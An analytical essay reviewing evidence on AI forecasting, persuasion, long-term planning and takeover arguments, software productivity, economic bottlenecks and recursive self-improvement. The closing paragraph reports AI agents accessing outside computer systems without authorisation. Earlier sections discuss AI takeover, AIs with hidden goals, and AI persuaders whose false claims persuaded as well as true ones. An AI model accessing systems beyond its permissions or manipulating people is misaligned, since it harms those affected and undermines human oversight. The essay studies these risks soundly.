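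Luck matters a lot in a forecasting tournament with few questions. If two forecasters are equally good and each has an even chance of doing better on any question, one of them will lead by at least 30 to 20 in about a fifth of 50-question tournaments. Coming first among hundreds of contestants takes luck as well as skill, so if a person or an AI system won one tournament, that would not show which is the better forecaster.

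Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* report a larger comparison, from a separate tournament that ran from January to April 2026. The tournament included 173 bots and 297 scored questions, all about events whose outcomes nobody yet knew. Professional forecasters narrowly beat the bots. Seven of the ten best bot makers were hobbyists, so building a good bot apparently doesn't require a large company's resources.

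Results from ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI and human forecasters, are more favourable to AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems have probably caught up with the superforecasters. AI systems first matched them on computer-generated questions based on data such as share prices. One system has since ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets.

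However, the human panel last made forecasts in 2024, on a different set of questions, as Lightning Rod, a company with its own entry on ForecastBench, acknowledges in *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. If recent questions are easier or harder than those, the adjustment for difficulty may favour one side.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extended the trend in AI forecasting scores to July 2026 and added an allowance for the search tools and other software that developers build around a model. It estimated that the best AI systems scored about 31 points, against 36 for the top professionals, and would match them in about six months. Several people in the field thought this underestimated recent progress, and a few leading superforecasters were no longer confident that they could beat AI. The article pointed to the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions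 a season, as a direct test.

Tests on past events give weaker evidence. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses an AI system that scored 0.0934 on 177 old questions, slightly better than a human crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). But the researchers had applied a statistical correction to the system's probabilities and not to the crowd's. Without the correction, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Information about what happened can also leak into such tests, for example through web pages edited after the event.

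In these forecasts of events weeks or months ahead, AI systems are close to the best people but not far ahead of them. Good forecasters might already be near the limit of what can be predicted, or AI systems might have only just caught up. If later systems kept improving on the same kinds of question, that would support the second explanation.

### Persuasion by text

AI has a much clearer lead in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something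 unrelated to politics.

The researchers tried hard to find people who could win. They offered prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose which proposals everyone would argue for.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Change in agreement, compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
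| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the proposals | 6.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI systems | Instructions to persuade by giving information | About 13 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI average, and the researchers estimated that the best of them was 4 points below it. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on which group the person came from.

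The AI systems apparently won because they wrote more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to the number of factual claims. The unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made fewer than five per conversation and were as persuasive as the restricted AI. The debaters may have chosen better claims or built more trust with each one.

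A machine that thinks and writes hundreds of times faster than a person still has an advantage in many tasks. But the experiment is weak evidence that a cleverer mind will find arguments people can't resist, because at the same pace and length the machine was about as persuasive as well-prepared experts.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI system increased it by 21.3p, more than three times as much.

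Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the change in agreement had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points for AI persuaders and from 7.3 to 0.4 for human persuaders, and the human effect was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable when participants made a new decision about four and a half months later. An AI system would have to keep talking to people to maintain their support.

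Each persuader in these experiments also argued without opposition. In an election, both parties could use the same AI, and much of its effect might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AI would then have great influence, because they could decide which positions their systems argue for.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or at "persuading people to act against" their own interests. They were more confident that it would not outperform teams of people, "especially if augmented with simple automated tools".

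*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that new evidence has already contradicted these predictions or soon will. That claim is premature for forecasting. Professionals still beat the bots in spring 2026, and matching superforecasters is not the same as meaningfully outperforming them. ForecastBench also doesn't compare AI with a team of people using their own tools, the case Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident about. But the trend is against their predictions, and a few years of clear wins by AI on new questions would prove them wrong.

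The persuasion experiments contradict the general idea that AI can't do much better than trained people, but they don't settle the narrower prediction about people acting against their own interests. Changing your mind about a policy is not against your interests, and it isn't clear that giving a few pence to a charity is either. A better test would ask people to risk a large loss, for example by handing over their savings or ignoring their employer's security rules. Nobody could ethically run that experiment with real losses, although human fraudsters do sometimes persuade people to hand over their savings.

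### Long plans in an unpredictable world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that chaos keeps AI from outplaying people in the long run. They accept that AI may greatly surpass people at "short-term" tasks, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, where someone can judge the finished work on its own merits. But a strategy for a company or a country takes years to succeed or fail, and its results depend on many other people. They think extra skill brings diminishing returns over such long periods, because even the best forecaster eventually does no better than someone with a simple rule of thumb.

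They compare a company with an AI chief executive to one with a human chief executive and AI engineers. In their view, most of the benefit comes from the engineers, so the second company would do about as well. People trying to stop a hostile AI would likewise have AI tools. As evidence, they cite the Swedish tests, on which chief executives and politicians scored lower than doctors.

They also think training an AI to make long plans is difficult. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 1 in 200 attempts gets through 50 steps, so the system rarely has a success to learn from. Chess programs and AlphaGo Zero can cope with this because they can replay a position any number of times, which a company can't do.

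The best reply is that an agent can gain power reliably without predicting events far ahead. A casino can't predict a single spin of a roulette wheel, but on a European wheel it keeps an average of 2.7% of the money bet on red. After 10,000 bets of £1, it expects to be £270 ahead, with a standard deviation of about £100, so it makes a profit more than 99% of the time. Money, technology and allies are useful in nearly any future, and an agent that is slightly better at acquiring them can pull ahead while revising its plans as events happen. It also needs to predict events only slightly further ahead than its opponents do. An army that can predict the weather one day further ahead than the enemy may gain a decisive advantage.

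Barak and Edelman could answer that a casino's strategy is simple, so anyone can copy it. If the policies that work over decades are mostly simple, people with good tools will follow them about as well as a superhuman planner would. That is plausible for saving and investing, but less so in a conflict, where an opponent keeps looking for flaws in whatever simple policy people adopt.

Their argument also requires the tools to be trustworthy. They point out that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, which is true of a proof or a program with good tests. But it is much harder to check that a plan to prevent biological attacks has no gaps. If people can't check the work, they have to trust the AI that did it, which might have goals of its own.

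Barak and Edelman also doubt that greater intelligence helps much with manipulation, and give the example of trying to talk a dog into giving up a bone. But people do take bones from dogs, by offering something better or by frightening them. The dog is also a poor model of a person because it can't follow an argument, unlike the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, many of whom changed their minds.

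### From closed contests to open-ended power

The rules of chess fix what each side may do and how the winner is decided, so the loser can't add pieces or unplug the computer. People in a real conflict can bring in reinforcements, shut off an opponent's computer or refuse to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to read an AI system's messages, but outside an experiment most people can ignore 294-word messages from a stranger.

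Power over a society also requires many abilities at once, and skill at one task can't replace skill at the others. Leela's skill at chess, for example, can't help it raise money. An AI system that argued well but planned badly might win supporters and then fail to use them effectively.

Some features of closed contests limit what a machine can do. Chess rules prevent Leela from acquiring a second computer, making a secret agreement or choosing a weaker opponent. An AI system in the wider world might be able to do all three, so its results in games could also understate what it could achieve. Leela also can't add to its forces by recruiting, as Cortés did when he multiplied his army with the Aztecs' enemies.

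## What more capable AI models have changed since 2023

AI models have improved very quickly since 2023, while laws, factories and human brains have hardly changed. If greater ability has much larger effects, some important outcomes should also have changed since then.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, a score of 125.8, and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos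 Preview at at least 16 hours, about the longest that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

Neither number measures general intelligence directly. As with IQ scores, a score of 167 on Epoch's index doesn't mean a model is a third more intelligent than GPT-4, and a time horizon 270 times longer doesn't mean 270 times the intelligence. METR also tests models mostly on software tasks with clear criteria for success. Chollet's objection applies too, since developers train models on problems like those in the tests. But current models can do far more than those of 2023, including the work in mathematics and persuasion described earlier.

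### Code written and software used

Programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer who was active exactly a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI without the researchers knowing.

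A *commit* is a saved set of changes, a *pull request* is a request for colleagues to add changes to a shared project, and a *release* is a finished version for users. The table shows the increases about five to seven months after adoption.

| | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer | All tools, including agents that work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | about 1,630% |
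| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | about 150% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The last column adds up separate estimates for each kind of tool, so it doesn't describe a single group of people. Some of the increase may also reflect developers adopting new tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, made 23% more commits in the long run. That is too small to explain most of the increase in commits with AI tools. It is similar in size to the increase in releases, though Docker users' releases would be a better comparison.

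Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays fixed, the next stage produces

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. They chose the numbers to fit the autocomplete results. With unlimited code, A⁻³ falls to zero and the next stage's output rises by only 59%. Repeating the calculation through all five later stages gives only about 9% more releases. Agents that work alongside the developer raised releases by 20%, more than this model allows for a tool that only writes code. The likely reason is that they also help with later stages, such as summarising changes for reviewers. The researchers call the model highly stylised, but it suggests that more capable AI increases final output mainly by taking on more kinds of work.

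Even released software has no effect if nobody uses it. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not grow, and neither did downloads of new Android apps or Chrome browser extensions. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more time for apps than before. If people have no more time, better programming can change which apps they use but not how much time they spend on apps overall.

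The data omit most software that companies write for their own use, and they describe people who chose to adopt AI. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) studied 160,097 developers, whether or not they used AI. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and raised code contributions by only 3.6%.

### Do better models have larger effects?

Most studies of AI at work compare people who have access to a model with people who don't. This measures the total effect of having a model, but the claim that general intelligence has large effects also concerns how much a better model adds.

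Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, within three weeks of its launch in 2025. The effect on their commits was fairly steady for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November. Early users of GitHub's autocomplete, whose model did not improve during the months studied, showed no similar rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, rather than practice, explain most of the growth in the effect.

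*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion. The researchers studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked staff in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. They looked for jumps in output after new models came out. As a check, they ran the same test on a made-up release in August 2025 and found a jump as large as those after real releases. The company's use of AI was growing so fast that any date would have appeared to show a jump. The same problem could affect the Claude Code result, although the contrast with autocomplete makes that result more convincing.

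The company met its target. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also got longer, so developers were probably not just dividing the same work into smaller pieces. But output was rising across the whole company, and in their main estimate the researchers attribute a 46% increase to AI. Two stricter methods, which compared AI adopters only with colleagues who had not yet started, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically reliable. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

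Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer projects, compared with about 12% in projects the company had started before 2022, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

Human reviewers could not keep up, and the share of pull requests they reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often than before, although some faults take years to appear. Nobody measured how much the additional code was worth to the company or its customers.

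Randomised trials avoid the problem that keen developers adopt AI first. In one that Joel Becker and colleagues published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to be careful with estimates based on asking programmers how much AI helps them.

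### Adoption and profits

Outside software, the evidence comes mostly from surveys. The consulting firm McKinsey reports in *The state of AI in 2026* that among companies with over $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, cites a US Census survey in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

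Both results show change that is slow compared with the improvement in the models. But "any effect on profit" is a crude measure, because it counts a company the same way before and after its gain from AI triples. Profits can also stay flat when AI is very useful. If every accounting firm halves its costs, competition will probably force them all to cut their prices, and the benefit will go to their customers.

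### Novices in a laboratory

Few randomised trials have tested whether AI helps people with physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that represent the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

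Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three main tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

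These models did very well on written tests of biology, but their users still had to do the work by hand. Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them most, presumably because videos show the physical steps. The models also made mistakes in the part of the work that depended on analysing genetic sequences, so the difficulty wasn't only physical.

The researchers had also given participants a test of nonverbal reasoning. Among participants without AI, high scorers were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The pattern was similar among those with AI, though less certain, so AI did not clearly make up for differences in people's reasoning.

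The trial provides little evidence about current systems because models have improved considerably since mid-2025. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with models from 2026.

### How slow steps limit the whole

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a computer's work has a limited effect on the whole. The same arithmetic applies to any process whose steps follow one another. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

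total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose half of a ten-day job becomes ten times as fast. That half now takes 0.5 days instead of five, but the other half still takes five. The whole job takes 5.5 days, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast.

| Share of the work that speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
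| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If AI can do half the work ten times faster than people, making it another ten times faster raises the total speed-up only from 1.8 to 2.0. If it can do 99% of the work, the same improvement raises the total speed-up from about 9 to 50. The gain from a faster model therefore depends heavily on how much of the work it can do. A more intelligent model may also be able to do more of the work, which could matter more than its speed.

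The formula assumes that people leave the remaining work as it was. The company that He and colleagues studied instead let many changes through without human review. Organisations can often drop or redesign a slow step, but this is risky if the step was there to catch mistakes.

### Weak links in the economy

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) applies similar reasoning to whole economies. He points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can do a calculation almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. Jones calls the steps that hold back the rest "weak links".

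Demirer and colleagues note that Jones's version of the limit is 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of spending on the automated tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise total output by at most about 2% (a factor of 1/0.98). This assumes that people can't easily replace other goods with software. If free software let companies do without many of their offices or vehicles, the gain would be larger.

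Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) discusses Jones's evidence that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electric lighting, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time, and none of them seems to have changed the long-run rate. They may still have mattered a lot, because growth might have fallen well below 2% without them.

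In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that American businesses would have had 87% less productivity growth after 1950 if they had automated no new tasks, even if their existing machines had improved just as much. One weakness is that Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to work out which tasks firms had automated and when, which they call a "heroic measurement".

The projections depend on how fast automation spreads. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth keeps accelerating and incomes become infinite around 2060. Incomes can't actually become infinite, but the result shows that weak links in the model only delay explosive growth until machines have taken over the last of them.

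Critics think this could come much sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects automation to come earlier, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to economists' belief that bottlenecks seriously limit growth. The disagreement is only partly about how intelligent AI will become, since Jones also expects very capable machines.

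### How much AI speeds up AI research

A small advantage in AI research might compound. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its software in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

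These shares don't measure how much faster research goes. Suppose researchers spend 30% of their time writing code, and AI does 80% of that coding instantly. That saves 24% of their time (0.3 × 0.8), so research goes only about 1.3 times as fast. It would go faster if AI also chose good experiments or fixed failed ones, and slower if people had to spend much of the saved time checking the code.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. Better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they also make AI more capable, which helps with the search. Progress accelerates if, with both effects combined, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the amount of improvement made each year by more than 1%.

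Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms directly raises yearly improvement by 0.4%. It also raises AI capability by 0.8%, and each 1% increase in capability raises yearly improvement by 0.5%. The total effect on yearly improvement is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.8%. This is below 1%, so the growth rate falls over time. If AI became more useful in research and the 0.5% rose to 0.8%, the total would be 1.04%, and the growth rate would rise.

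Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the available data that AI progress will accelerate only if each extra point on Epoch's index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents. At 14 points a year, Epoch's estimate of the recent trend, a 9% gain per point would more than triple research productivity annually. That would still be too little for the feedback loop to sustain itself, because later improvements are harder to find.

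The 9% comes partly from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and Becker's trial shows that people can misjudge this badly. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the uncertainty is vast. They also see evidence that the effect is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The rapid rise in Epoch's index can't establish whether AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of such a loop. Companies can speed up progress by buying more chips and hiring more people, and a real loop could go unnoticed for some time if each improvement takes months to affect research.

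Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the "broad" capabilities that most of the economy needs. A feedback loop that accelerated only the narrow ones would not have much effect on the world.

### From capability to effect

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect large gains in AI ability but small changes in the rest of the world. In their account, better AI methods affect the world only after companies turn them into useful products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. They compare this with electricity. Factory owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their factories to give each machine its own motor.

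The software evidence fits this account well. AI greatly increased the amount of code written, but had less effect on releases and no visible effect on the total use of new apps. If this account is right, more intelligent models would do little to speed up the later steps, because those depend on people's habits, trust and attention.

One reply is that the later steps take time, so today's outcomes partly reflect the weaker models of a year or two ago. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers' output doubled only after about nine months of using AI. A survey taken partway through such a process would understate the eventual effect. But if this lag is the main reason the effects have been small so far, they should grow over the next few years even if models stop improving.

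A stronger reply is that the effects of partial automation are a poor guide to the effects of full automation. Under the formula, if AI makes half the work instant, adding another 1% of the work raises the total speed-up from 2 to about 2.04, but going from 98% to 99% raises it from 50 to 100. As *Explosive growth from AI automation* puts it, the last tasks to be automated "remove the final bottlenecks". Someone who had watched only the first half of the work being automated would greatly underestimate the effect of automating the second. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) also cites work by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which explosive growth is possible before every bottleneck is gone, provided that automation spreads fast enough.

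That reply depends on machines eventually doing nearly everything, but greater ability won't remove some limits. AI can't create more land, and voters may insist that people make certain decisions. The evidence so far shows that the share of work AI can do has grown, since newer tools helped with stages of software development that autocomplete did not affect, but it can't show how close to full automation AI will get.

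These bottlenecks offer less protection against harm. Jones warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but speed up its risks, because a chain fails when any one link breaks. A hospital needs electricity, staff, medicines and working computers to treat patients, but an attacker only has to disable one of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had accessed outside computer systems without authorisation, which neither company had intended. An AI system could do serious damage well before it could run a company or a laboratory without people, because causing damage takes much less control.
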